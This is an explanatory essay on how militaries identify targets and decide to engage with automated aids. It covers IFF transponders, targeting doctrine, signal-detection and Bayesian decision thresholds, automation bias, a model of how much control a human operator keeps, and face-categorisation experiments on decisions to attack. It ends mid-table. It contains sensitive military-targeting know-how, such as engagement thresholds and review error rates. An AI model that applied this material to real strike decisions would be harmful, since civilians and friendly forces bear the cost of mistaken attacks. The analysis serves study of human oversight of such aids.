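# How people identify targets and decide to engage with the help of automation

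## From detecting something to deciding whether to fire

Combat identification is the military task of working out what a detected object is, well enough to decide whether to attack it. The object, which soldiers call a contact, may be an aircraft on a radar screen, a vehicle in a drone's video or a building in a satellite photograph. Somebody has to categorise the contact by giving it a label such as friend, hostile or civilian. Somebody, often a different person, then makes the engagement decision, which is whether to attack or hold fire.

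Machines have helped people identify targets since the Second World War, when air forces began fitting aircraft with transponders that reply to a coded radio query. Today, software may also mark a vehicle as a tank or propose a list of buildings to bomb. Here, an aid means any automated system that gives a person a label, an alert or a recommendation. No aid is always right, so users have to judge when to follow it. Psychologists, political scientists and accident investigators have studied how well they do this.

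The pace of recent wars has made the question more pressing. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, a Royal United Services Institute paper (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), cites reports of nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

### An incoming aircraft

Suppose a warship's radar picks up a return from 150 kilometres away. The return shows only that something there reflects radio waves. The ship's computer joins successive returns into a track, a running record of the object's position, height, speed and heading. The crew can now follow the object, but they still don't know what it is.

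The next step is to label the track. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the American doctrine for air defence, describes two broad ways to do this. Positive identification uses evidence about the aircraft itself, such as a fighter pilot's sighting, its electronic emissions, its known point of take-off or a reply from its transponder. Procedural identification depends on whether the aircraft keeps to the corridors, heights and times that commanders have set. A crew may assume that an aircraft following these rules is friendly, and that one breaking them is hostile if nobody has positively identified it. Under such a rule, an airliner that has strayed can look the same as a bomber on its way to attack. The doctrine also lets crews extend one aircraft's label to others flying in formation with it, a method it describes as "guilt by association" and whose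 risks it acknowledges.

A logic tree then sorts the track into friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. Standing orders determine which of these a crew may fire at. Under "weapons free", it may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at what it has identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", it may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. An unknown aircraft is therefore a permitted target under "weapons free" but not under "weapons tight".

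Labelling a track does not by itself authorise anyone to shoot. The Joint Chiefs of Staff separate the authority to assign an identity from the authority to commit. Commit authority lets a unit prepare an attack by sending a fighter to intercept or telling a missile battery to follow the target, but the unit also needs engagement authority to fire. A commander can delegate commit authority to a local unit and keep engagement authority at a higher level, so that no junior headquarters escalates a conflict by accident.

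The doctrine defines combat identification as a characterisation accurate enough "to support an engagement decision", which leaves the commander to decide how much certainty is enough. The U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* notes a single verb change in the definition in the newer 2023 edition, from "attaining" to "achieving".

### A building on a target list

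Suppose an analyst believes a building is an enemy command post. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the American doctrine for targeting, the analyst nominates the building as a target and opens an electronic folder for the intelligence, planning and legal material. Once the folder meets a set standard, the building joins a list of candidates. A board then validates it by checking that an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may use force. Once validated, the building goes onto the joint target list, or onto a restricted list if some condition applies, such as a ban on cluster munitions. Planners match weapons to it and estimate the harm to its surroundings. The commander approves a ranked list of targets, which staff use to write orders for the crews.

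Hospitals, schools, embassies and other protected places belong on a separate no-strike list, which staff are supposed to update continuously. If the likely harm to civilians exceeds a set limit, the defence secretary or the president decides. Tollast and colleagues describe a similar British approach, in which planners must quantify and reduce the risk to civilians, and someone with the authority to do so must then accept the remaining risk.

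In this case, an analyst categorises the building near the start by recording what it is for. Nearly every later step depends on that record. This includes the collateral damage estimate, because a planner who believes the occupants are soldiers will not count them as civilians.

Vetting is the check on the record itself, that is, on whether the intelligence describing the target is accurate and current. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make it optional. A commander can ask the intelligence agencies to vet a target that carries a high risk of mischaracterisation, or one that may serve military and civilian purposes at once. The doctrine advises against vetting everything, on the ground that it would strain the agencies and take attention from the risky cases. The agencies' answer does not bind the commander, who may attack regardless. (The text is not quite consistent here, since it goes on to describe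 validation as something that happens "once vetted".)

The argument about scarce analysts is fair, but the arrangement depends on somebody already suspecting that the label could be wrong. If everyone is confident in a wrong label, nobody has a reason to question it. Validation may not catch the mistake either. A board that reads "command post" in the folder will ask whether it may lawfully attack a command post, and the answer can be yes even if the building is now a clinic.

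### Where aids come in

An aid can help at any point in either sequence. At detection, it gives a cue. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes computer-vision models that pick out soldiers, tanks and aircraft in live sensor feeds, and platforms that combine satellite, radar, acoustic and social-media data. At categorisation, the aid may be a transponder query or a system that assigns the label by itself, as Aegis warships and Patriot missile batteries can. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that automatic labelling reduces the crew's work and speeds up identification in a crowded sky, but warn that it can also lead to friendly fire, attacks on civilians, or an enemy being identified as a friend.

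An aid may propose the building as a target or rank it against hundreds of others. The American Maven Smart System is the best-known platform for managing this work. Later, software can recommend what to do, including which weapon to use or whether to fire at all.

Wood and colleagues also distinguish advisory, recommendatory and executory systems by how large a part they play in a decision. Read plainly, those terms make a transponder reply advisory and a ranked target list recommendatory. An automatic labeller is harder to classify because it leaves the decision to fire to a person but executes the categorisation itself, and that person may never see the contact without a label. More broadly, Wood and colleagues complain that critics talk about "AI" in general when an objection to one of these systems often doesn't apply to another.

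Identification friend or foe (IFF), the oldest of these aids, is less conclusive than its name suggests. An interrogator on the ship sends a coded query, and a transponder on the aircraft replies. Civil air traffic control also uses one of the several IFF modes. A reply in that mode shows only that the transponder works and what code the pilot has set, and a military aircraft can send one as easily as an airliner can. Modes 4 and 5 use encryption, and a valid reply in either is strong evidence of a friend because outsiders should not have the key. Even then, a crew can attach the reply to the wrong track when two aircraft fly close together.

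A missing reply is much harder to interpret. An enemy aircraft will not answer an encrypted query, but neither will an airliner, which has no key. A friendly aircraft may fail to answer because its transponder is broken or switched off, because it carries the previous day's key, or because a wing blocks the antenna in a turn. A missing reply therefore leaves the aircraft's identity unknown, and the exchange cannot identify a foe. Procedures matter as well as equipment. In November 2001 a US military requirements council told the services to strengthen their Mode 4 procedures, which led to the ALSA Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002), a manual for all four services.

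### How much time there is to check

Militaries divide targeting by timing. Deliberate targeting covers targets that planners have identified and located in advance, often by days or weeks according to Tollast and colleagues. Dynamic targeting covers targets that emerge during operations, usually within the current 24 hours. Some cases fall between the two, as when planners prepare an attack on a mobile missile launcher and then wait for somebody to find it.

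For dynamic targets, the Joint Chiefs of Staff set out six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Positive identification happens in the "fix" step, when sensors confirm what the object is and exactly where it is. The "target" step covers validation, the legal check and approval. If the sensors lose the object, the crew may have to repeat the "fix" step. Under the doctrine, staff should apply the same diligence as in deliberate targeting, but they may know the target in less detail when they attack it. A single aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can complete all six steps with much less outside coordination.

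The warship's crew has even less time. An aircraft flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers 15 kilometres a minute, so one detected 150 kilometres away could be overhead in ten minutes, and an attacker could release a missile well before then. Labelling, checking and approval all have to fit into that time.

Planners have weeks to prepare a strike on the building, but the intelligence in the target folder ages during that time and may not have been checked recently when the strike begins. Under American doctrine, the steps for a planned target during execution "simply confirm, verify, and validate previous decisions", though intelligence agencies should have a chance to restate their concerns if much time has passed since validation. Not all allies interpret the duty to check again in the same way. When NATO (2016) issued an earlier edition of its targeting doctrine, Italy entered a reservation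 stating that positive identification must always take place at the execution stage only for dynamic targets. On that reading, a target identified during planning does not always have to be identified again before it is struck.

More targets also mean less time to review each one. Tollast and colleagues contrast counter-terrorism campaigns, which may involve one planned operation every few weeks, with industrial warfare, where there may be hundreds of targets a day. They mention a European general who wants to identify 3,000 a day. At that rate, a hundred reviewers working twelve-hour shifts would have 24 minutes for each target. Faster software shortens the search for targets, but checking them necessarily takes time. Tollast and colleagues reject the idea that legal and ethical safeguards could speed up the cycle. According to UK Defence Journal, they compare safeguards to friction, which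 cannot make a moving object go faster.

### The errors and who bears them

A mistaken attack can hit one's own or allied forces, which is called fratricide, or civilians who had no part in the decision. The opposite error is to leave a real enemy alone. If the warship's crew makes that error, the crew or whatever the ship is protecting may be hit within minutes. If the enemy command post in the building is left alone, it keeps working, and the harm comes later, to troops who may never learn that anyone considered attacking it. An air-defence crew therefore has a personal reason to fire when in doubt, which the planners of a strike on a building usually lack.

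Doctrine allows commanders to risk more of one kind of error to reduce the risk of the other. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of a mass attack by aircraft and cruise missiles that might carry weapons of mass destruction. A commander may then accept less certain identification, and more risk of friendly fire, to keep any of them from getting through.

Signal-detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, provides a way to count these errors. In an invented example, an aid watches 200 contacts, 20 of them hostile. Its designers can set it to raise an alarm only on strong evidence (strict) or on weaker evidence (lenient).

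| Contact and response | Strict setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile, alarm (hit) | 16 | 18 |
| Hostile, no alarm (miss) | 4 | 2 |
| Not hostile, alarm (false alarm) | 18 | 36 |
| Not hostile, no alarm (correct rejection) | 162 | 144 |

The lenient setting halves the misses and doubles the false alarms. The aid has not become any better at telling the two classes apart; it has only become readier to answer "hostile". That readiness is its response bias. How well it separates the classes is its sensitivity, usually written d′ and calculated as

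d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. The strict setting has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, which gives 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12. The lenient setting, with 90% and 20%, gives 1.28 − (−0.84), which is 2.12 again. A change of setting exchanges one error for the other, and only greater sensitivity can reduce both. The best setting depends on how common hostile contacts are and on what each error costs. The same arithmetic applies to a person, or to a person and an aid working together.

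### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias means relying on an aid more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, divide it into errors of commission and omission. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when an officer fires on an airliner because the system has labelled it hostile. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the aid raised no alert, as when an officer never looks at a dangerous track because the system has not marked it. Algorithm aversion means rejecting an aid's advice in favour of one's own judgement, and it can persist even when people have evidence that the aid is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues point out that the two are not simply opposite ends of one scale, since a person free of automation bias need not be averse to algorithms. Human-factors researchers, who study how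 people work with machines, use the older terms "misuse" for relying on an aid too much and "disuse" for relying on it too little.

They also distinguish two habits that people usually call trust. Compliance is acting when the aid raises an alarm, and reliance, in this narrower sense, is relaxing when it doesn't. An aid can deserve a lot of one and little of the other. At the strict setting in the table, 16 of the 34 alarms are correct, so an officer who fired at every alarm would be wrong more often than right. Of the 166 contacts that raise no alarm, 162 are harmless, so the officer has good reason to give this group less attention, though the other four are hostile.

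All of these terms describe a person's behaviour relative to what the aid's record would justify. An officer who follows a wrong label from an aid that is right 99 times in 100 has not necessarily shown automation bias, and one who overrules a poor aid has not shown aversion. To tell bias from bad luck, an investigator needs to know how often the aid is right in similar conditions and what else the officer could have seen at the time.

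## How an ideal decision-maker would use an imperfect aid

The usual standard for how much trust an aid deserves comes from probability theory. It describes what a person would do if they knew the aid's error rates and how common enemies were, had decided how bad each kind of mistake would be, and combined all of this without error. No soldier decides like this, but researchers can compare real decisions with the ideal ones.

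### What "unknown" means

A soldier might point a rifle-mounted IFF device at a distant figure. We assume for now that everyone in view is either a friend or an enemy, and that the device never identifies an enemy as a friend. It can then be wrong only when a friend fails to answer, in which case the soldier sees "unknown", the same result as for an enemy.

Bayes' rule, which revises a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that an unknown contact is hostile:

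P(hostile | unknown) = h / [h + (1 − h)(1 − r)]

Here h is the share of contacts that are hostile, and r is the share of friends who answer. Every enemy comes up as unknown, and so does every friend who doesn't answer, so the share of contacts that come up as unknown is h plus the share that are friends who don't answer.

| Friendly share of contacts | Friends who answer | Chance that an unknown contact is hostile |
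|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.91 |
| 50% | 67% | 0.75 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.53 |

Of 1,000 contacts in the top row, 500 are enemies and 50 are friends who don't answer, so 500 of the 550 unknowns are hostile. In the bottom row, there are only 100 enemies and 90 of the 900 friends don't answer, so 100 of the 190 unknowns are hostile. The device is the same in both rows, so a soldier who knows only that 90% of friends answer can't tell whether an unknown contact has a 91% chance of being an enemy or a 53% chance.

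The calculation combines what the soldier believed beforehand with what the device added. An enemy never answers and a friend fails to answer 10% of the time, so silence is ten times as likely from an enemy as from a friend. Multiplying the earlier odds that the contact is hostile by this number, called the likelihood ratio, gives the new odds. In the bottom row, odds of 1 to 9 become 10 to 9. If only 67% of friends answer, silence multiplies the odds by about three.

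When civilians are present, a missing reply is much weaker evidence that a contact is hostile. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 contacts are friends, 200 are enemies and 400 are civilians with no transponder. If 90% of the friends answer, 640 contacts come up as unknown, and only 31% of those are hostile.

### Where to set the threshold

The soldier can also look at the figure. Signal-detection theory represents what the soldier sees as a single number. This number tends to be higher for enemies than for others, but the two ranges overlap. The soldier attacks when the number exceeds a cutoff.

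The best cutoff depends on costs. Let F be the extra cost of attacking a contact that isn't hostile, compared with holding fire, and let M be the extra cost of holding fire against one that is. If p is the probability of hostility once all the evidence is in, attacking has the lower expected cost when pM is greater than (1 − p)F. Writing p in terms of the probability P before the soldier looked gives the rule that Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, take from signal-detection theory. Attack when

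likelihood ratio of what the soldier sees > [(1 − P) / P] × (F / M).

The right-hand side is the prior odds against hostility multiplied by the cost ratio, and its usual symbol is β. If the evidence follows two normal curves of equal width, the cutoff sits at c = ln β / d′, in standard deviations from the midpoint between the curves. A negative c means a readiness to attack on weak evidence. (The online supplement *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives the same formula for equal costs.)

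The aid affects the decision by changing P. Suppose a soldier's own eyesight gives a sensitivity of 1.5, the two mistakes are equally bad, and half the contacts are hostile. Without a device, β is 1 and the best cutoff is 0. If the soldier has a device that 90% of friends answer and it reads "unknown", the odds against hostility are 0.1 and the best cutoff is ln(0.1)/1.5, or about −1.5. If only 67% of friends answer, the best cutoff after "unknown" is about −0.7.

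Over 1,000 contacts, half of them hostile, the difference looks like this:

| Policy | Friends attacked | Enemies left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Eyesight only | 113 | 113 |
| 90% answer: fire at every unknown | 50 | 0 |
| 90% answer: best cutoff | 39 | 6 |
| 67% answer: fire at every unknown | 165 | 0 |
| 67% answer: best cutoff | 82 | 34 |

With the better device, looking at unknown targets before deciding whether to fire is barely better than firing at all of them. It spares 11 of the 50 friends whose transponders fail, but lets 6 enemies go. The ideal soldier still fires at the other 39 friends because the lack of a reply already makes them seem likely to be enemies. With the worse device, looking helps more, cutting the total number of mistakes from 165 to 116.

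All of this assumes that killing a friend is as bad as sparing an enemy. If it is ten times as bad, β after an "unknown" response from the better device goes back up to 1 and the cutoff returns to 0.

### Inferring reliance from the shift

Most aids can both miss targets and raise false alarms, so an ideal user needs one cutoff when the aid gives an alert and another when it stays silent. Meyer and Kuchar work through a case in which the person and the aid each have a sensitivity of 1 and a miss costs twice as much as a false alarm. The person's best cutoff is −0.69 without the aid, −1.32 after an alert and 0.31 when the aid stays silent.

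The costs and base rates affect both cutoffs equally, so they drop out when one is subtracted from the other. On the log scale, the ideal difference is

ln β(alert) − ln β(no alert) = ln [P(alert | not hostile) / P(alert | hostile)] − ln [P(no alert | not hostile) / P(no alert | hostile)].

Every term on the right side of the equation describes the aid, so an experimenter can calculate how far the aid's answer should shift a participant without knowing how bad the participant thinks it is to kill someone on their own side, as long as that opinion doesn't change during the experiment. Meyer and Kuchar divide the observed shift by the ideal one. A ratio of 1 means the participant gives the aid the right weight, a higher ratio means too much, and a lower ratio means too little.

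With the rifle-mounted device, a reply proves that the contact is a friend, so the ideal user never fires after a reply and there is no finite cutoff to measure in that case. Experimenters can instead compare the cutoff after "unknown" with the cutoff without the device, or compare devices of different quality, as some combat identification experiments have done. The ideal shift from no device to "unknown" is again the same whatever the base rate. When 90% of contacts are friendly, the best cutoff falls from about 1.5 without the device to about −0.1 after "unknown", which is as large a move as from 0 to −1.5.

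To find a participant's actual cutoff, the experimenter counts shots at unknown contacts and calculates c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]. If a participant whose unaided cutoff was 0 fires at 90% of the enemies and 41% of the silent friends, sensitivity is 1.5 and c is about −0.5. The participant has moved towards firing, but only a third as far as the better device warrants.

This measures how much weight someone gives the aid, but not how they reach a decision. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, point out that any tendency to agree with the aid will produce a shift. Someone might decide on their own first, then toss a coin whenever the aid disagreed. They would say "hostile" more often after an alert and so appear to have two cutoffs, though they used only one. When Bartlett and McCarley gave people a 93% reliable aid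 for judging whether a pattern of dots was mostly blue or mostly orange, performance came closest to the two least efficient of the seven strategies they modelled.

A small shift can also come from a false belief. A soldier who has the better device but thinks that only 67% of friends answer will choose −0.7, which is the right choice given that belief. Another soldier may know the true rate but fail to act on it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates these two faults and objects to defining appropriate reliance as simply following the aid when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The distinction matters in practice because telling soldiers the true answer rate should help the one with the false belief but may do nothing for the other.

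### Adding a person to a machine

Meyer and Kuchar calculate that the gain from combining a person's judgement with an aid's is often tiny, even if the person combines them perfectly. A person and an aid that each have a sensitivity of 1 can reach about 1.3 together. If the same person works with an aid that has a sensitivity of 2, the best possible result is about 2.06. Part of the loss occurs because the aid answers only yes or no, without showing how strong its evidence was. If it did show this, the best possible sensitivity would be the square root of the sum of the two squared sensitivities, or about 2.24 for that pair.

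Using an aid imperfectly can easily cancel a gain of 0.06. A person who keeps overruling a much better aid makes the pair perform worse than the aid would alone, and a person who defers to a poor aid performs worse than they would without it. Meyer and Kuchar reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that people tend to give good aids too little weight and worthless ones too much.

Review is still useful. Suppose a machine nominates 1,000 targets, 10% of which are wrong, and a reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones but also rejects 5% of the right ones.

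| | Wrong targets | Right targets |
|---|---|---|
| Nominated | 100 | 900 |
| Rejected | 60 | 45 |
| Approved | 40 | 855 |

The error rate on the approved list falls from 10% to about 4.5%. Review has prevented 60 wrong attacks but also 45 right ones, so it is worthwhile if a wrong attack is at least three-quarters as bad as a lost target. Most people would readily agree that it is when the wrong target is a family home. But people have still approved 40 wrong targets. At 3,000 nominations a day, the number the European general quoted earlier would like, they would approve 120 wrong targets daily.

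The reviewer could be stricter. If they were no better at telling good nominations from bad, catching 80% of the bad ones would mean rejecting about 131 good ones, and 20 wrong targets would still get through. In practice, the reviewer would need more time or more information to catch more bad nominations while rejecting fewer good ones.

### When both see the same evidence

A second reviewer as good as the first would catch 60% of the remaining 40 wrong targets and leave 16, but only if the two reviewers' mistakes are independent. If both read the same folder and reason in the same way, the second will approve the same 40.

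A person and an aid can make the same mistakes when they rely on the same faulty information. Suppose an aid nominates 100 wrong targets, 50 of them because of an out-of-date record of who uses a building. A reviewer who checks nominations against that record will find nothing wrong with those 50. Catching 60% of the other 50 still leaves 70 wrong targets on the approved list. A test that planted random errors among the nominations could accurately measure a 60% catch rate without revealing this problem.

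Shared evidence also makes people too sure. In the earlier example of 200 contacts, 20 of them hostile, the strict aid's alarm multiplied the odds of hostility by eight and was right 47% of the time. If an officer's separate observation is equally strong, the two together multiply the odds by 64, which raises the chance of hostility to 88%. If the officer has only looked at the picture the aid analysed and seen the same shape in it, the second opinion may add nothing, in which case the chance is still 47%. An officer who treats the two as separate will wrongly put it at 88%.

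Meyer and Kuchar's figures assume that, for any given true state of the contact, the person's information is independent of the aid's. They acknowledge that the two will often overlap and that their estimates of the benefit are therefore probably too high. The assumption is closer to true for the soldier with the rifle-mounted device, because a radio reply and a view through a sight fail for mostly different reasons, than for an analyst reading a machine's summary of intelligence reports, who has much less information that is independent of the machine.

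### How much of the decision is the person's

Governments often respond to worries about automated weapons by promising that a person will take part in each decision. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, ask how much that person would contribute. In their main example, a system classifies each object as a target or not, and an operator who also has some information of their own decides whether to engage.

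Their measure uses entropy, a quantity from information theory that expresses how unpredictable something is. If X is the operator's choice and Y is the aid's label, the operator's share is

H(X | Y) / H(X), where H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

The denominator, H(X), measures how hard it is to predict the operator's choice without knowing the aid's label. The numerator, H(X | Y), measures how hard it is on average when the label is known. The share is 0 if the operator always follows the label and 1 if the operator's choices are unrelated to it. Suppose the aid labels half of all objects as targets, and the operator engages 90% of those and 10% of the rest. H(X) is then 1 bit and H(X | Y) is 0.47 bits, so the share is 47%. If the operator instead engaged 98% and 2%, the share would be 14%.

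Douer and Meyer then assume an ideal operator who uses the two cutoffs described above and wants the same things as the aid's designers. The operator's share falls as the aid improves, even though the operator makes the final decision on every engagement. The share drops below 20% once the aid is more than twice as sensitive as the person, and is close to zero at three times. In the model, the share is the same whether the operator has to authorise each attack or can only stop it, because the operator receives the same information either way. Douer and Meyer conclude that rules requiring a human "in the loop" can be misleading, since a person may be blamed for outcomes they hardly influenced.

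The result changes if the operator and the designers disagree about how bad each kind of error is. With an aid three times as sensitive as the operator, a tenfold difference between the operator's threshold and the designers' raises the operator's share from under 10% to between 40% and 50%. An operator who thinks civilian deaths are far worse than the designers did has good reason to discount the aid's "target" label, no matter how well the aid separates the classes, because the designers set the label to appear on evidence that the operator finds too weak.

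*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tests whether people behave as the model predicts. Sixty students played factory inspectors, judging from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, with a red or green light as the aid. The experimenters controlled how informative the rectangles and the light were.

| Person's sensitivity | Aid's sensitivity | Predicted share | Observed share | Best combined sensitivity | Observed combined sensitivity |
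|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The model did well except when students who were weak judges had a strong aid. These students contributed almost four times as much as they should have, which reduced the pair's sensitivity to 2.0, below the 2.3 they would have reached by simply obeying the light.

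That shows a weakness in using the measure as a test of meaningful control. It records how far a person's choices depart from the aid's labels, whether or not the departures are any good, so an operator who ignored the aid and tossed coins would score 100%. It also doesn't give more weight to the departures that matter most. A reviewer who overrules the machine once in a hundred cases has a small share, even if that case was a hospital. The score also depends on which cases are counted. If only the 1,000 nominations above were counted, the reviewer's share would be 100%, because the machine gave them all the same label. The model's argument against treating a person's presence as proof of influence still holds, but a high score doesn't show that the influence did any good.

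### What the theory leaves out

The formulas require a base rate, which a crew in the field rarely has. The share of hostile contacts can change within an hour, and an aid's error rates in combat may differ from those in its trials. The result can depend heavily on the base rate the crew assumes. If 90% of friends answer, an unknown contact has a 91% chance of being hostile when half of all contacts are friendly, but only a 9% chance when 99% are. Douer and Meyer suggest running the calculation over a range of values to see which conclusions hold. This is more useful to a designer than to an officer who has two minutes to decide.

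Costs are even harder to determine, because people disagree about them and no measurement can settle the disagreement. Douer and Meyer note that the values in the formula could belong to the operator, the designer or the organisation that deploys the system. The people in the target area also have a stake, but nobody consults them. The rule can be applied with any ratio of costs. If someone decides that sparing an enemy is ten times as bad as attacking a bystander, the rule is to fire at anything with more than a 9% chance of being hostile.

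Legal duties don't fit easily into a cost ratio. Under "weapons tight" orders, operators may not fire on an unidentified aircraft except in self-defence, even if it is probably hostile. The law of war also requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify a target. The threshold rule cannot represent this duty because it takes the evidence as given and allows only two choices, to attack or to hold fire. Often the best choice is to wait and look again. Calculating the value of waiting would require modelling how fast the evidence improves and how fast the danger grows, but Douer and Meyer's model leaves out time.

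## Experiments on categorising before acting

Military procedures usually require people to label an aircraft or building before deciding whether to attack it. Labelling it "hostile" gives them no new information, so an ideal decision-maker would use the same cutoff for attacking with or without this step. If labelling does change the decision, two crews with the same evidence and orders may fire at different rates because only one had to label the contact first.

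Psychologists have used photographs of faces to study how categorising affects a later decision to act. Townsend, Silva, Spencer-Smith and Wenger began the work in 2000, and Busemeyer, Wang and Lambert-Mogiliansky published a second study in 2009. Wang and Busemeyer (2016), in *Interference effects of categorization on decision making*, describe both studies and add three experiments with 721 participants. The US Air Force partly funded the research.

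### The task

Participants read that NASA had sent them to the planet Meboo to learn about two groups, the Adoks and the Lorks. Adoks tend to have round faces and thin lips, and tend to be friendly. Lorks tend to have narrow faces and thick lips, and tend to be hostile. The instructions warn that neither tendency is absolute. (Some participants in the first of the three experiments got the opposite pairing of faces and groups, which made little difference to the results.)

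On each trial, the computer shows one of 34 photographs of men, edited so that half the faces are clearly narrow and half clearly round. The shapes are easy to tell apart, but they are a poor guide to which of two groups of aliens, Lorks or Adoks, a face belongs to. A narrow face is a Lork 60% of the time and an Adok 40% of the time, and the reverse is true for round faces. The participant presses a key to say "Adok" or "Lork", then another to choose an action. The instructions call the two actions "friendly" and "defensive", while the researchers' analysis calls them withdrawing and attacking. Attacking has a good outcome 70% of the time for a Lork and 30% for an Adok, and the odds are reversed for withdrawing. The screen then shows whether the label was right and what the action led to. In a good outcome the alien gives the participant $20, and in a bad one the participant gets mugged.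 Both outcomes are fictional, and the participants were students earning course credit.

On a label-first trial, the participant sees a face, labels its group, and then chooses an action. On a direct trial, the participant sees the face and chooses an action without giving a label. On a told trial, which Wang and Busemeyer added in 2016, the computer reveals the face's true group and the participant only chooses the action.

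On label-first and direct trials, the best policy is the same. Attacking a narrow face pays off with probability

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54,

and withdrawing from it with probability 0.46. A participant should therefore attack every narrow face and withdraw from every round one. Guessing "Adok" for a particular narrow face doesn't change these odds, because the guess rests on nothing except the face. Only the computer's label carries new information. Once the computer has identified a face as a Lork, attacking pays off 70% of the time, whatever the face looks like.

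### The law of total probability

The law of total probability allows one to work out how often something happens by splitting the cases into groups and adding up the parts. Here it gives

P(attack) = P(good) × P(attack | good) + P(bad) × P(attack | bad),

where "good" and "bad" are the participant's labels for Adok and Lork. Within the label-first trials this is just bookkeeping, since every attack follows one label or the other. The test is whether the total also matches how often the same people attack on direct trials. The interference effect is the direct rate minus the label-first total.

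In the 2009 study, 26 people labelled narrow faces "good" 19% of the time and then attacked 43% of those. They labelled the rest "bad" and attacked 64% of them. The total is

0.19 × 0.43 + 0.81 × 0.64 = 0.60.

On direct trials they attacked 69% of narrow faces, so the interference effect was 0.09. For round faces it was only 0.01.

The 69% attack rate without a label is also odd because it is higher than the 64% rate after participants called a face bad. If participants had silently sorted the faces and then acted as they did on label-first trials, their attack rate would have been between 43% and 64%, however they sorted the faces.

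The 2000 study tested for violations of the law in each person separately. According to Wang and Busemeyer, 25% of its 138 participants, or about 35 people, violated the law by a statistically significant margin. If the researchers used the conventional 5% threshold and one test per person, chance would account for about 7 of them.

### Three larger experiments

Wang and Busemeyer's first experiment repeated the 2009 design with 169 students and much less training. The second, with 286 students, added trials in which students were told the category, and halved the time limit for each response to five seconds. The third, with another 266 students, used the same design as the second but changed how often the appropriate action was rewarded, from 70% of the time to 60% for one group and 80% for the other.

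| Study | Participants | Narrow faces: attack after own "bad" label | Narrow faces: attack when deciding directly | Interference effect, narrow faces | Interference effect, round faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 26 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Experiment 1 | 169 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Experiment 2 | 286 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Experiment 3, 60% payoff | 129 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
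| Experiment 3, 80% payoff | 137 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

(The averages leave out people who gave every face of one shape the same label, since nobody can calculate how they would have acted after a label they never used.)

The effect for narrow faces appeared again, but at less than half its original size. Across the first two experiments, the mean effect was 0.035 for narrow faces (95% confidence interval 0.018 to 0.053) and 0.008 for round faces, with an interval that included zero. Wang and Busemeyer suggest that the shorter training weakened the effect. A small first study can also overstate an effect by luck, but their explanation has some independent support from the psychologist Robert Nosofsky, who repeated the second experiment with 18 people and the longer training. He found an effect of 0.11 for narrow faces and none for round ones.

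The odder result from 2009 did not hold up as well. In the first experiment, the direct rate was only one percentage point higher than the rate after a "bad" label, and in the later ones it was lower. These rates make an ordinary explanation arithmetically possible: people may sort the faces differently when they do it silently. For this to explain the second experiment, they would have to regard 96% of narrow faces as Lorks while saying so aloud for only 76%. Wang and Busemeyer think this unlikely, because having to give a label should focus attention on the group and so make the likelier answer more common. They also found in the first experiment that people gave the same labels whether or not an action followed. These two points do not quite settle how people sort the faces when they aren't asked for a label.

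The experiments have two weaknesses that bear on the narrow-face result. The first is that direct trials came in a later block than the label-first trials used for comparison, so participants had more practice by then. But if practice alone explained the result, people should also have attacked fewer round faces on the direct trials, and they didn't. The second is that labels and actions shared keys, with one key for "Lork" and "defensive" and the other for "Adok" and "friendly". On a label-first trial, a participant therefore either pressed the same key twice or switched keys, and some of the effect could come from key-pressing habits.

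The interference effect in the first experiment varied widely between individuals. Its standard deviation was 0.19 for narrow faces and 0.17 for round ones, several times the size of the average effect. Chance could produce most of this spread, because each person's rates came from only 17 trials of each kind. Someone with a constant 60% chance of attacking would show differences between two such sets with a standard deviation of about 0.17. Wang and Busemeyer tested whether chance could explain all of the spread. For round faces, 33 people had discrepancies of a size expected by chance in about 17, which suggests real effects in opposite directions that cancel out in the average. For narrow faces, the count was 21. With only 17 trials of each kind per person, it is hard to tell which individuals labelling affects.

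### Being told the label

The told trials show a much larger effect than any of the interference effects. In the second experiment, people attacked at these rates:

| Face and label | After giving the label themselves | After the computer gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, "bad" | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Narrow, "good" | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Round, "bad" | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Round, "good" | 0.33 | 0.28 |

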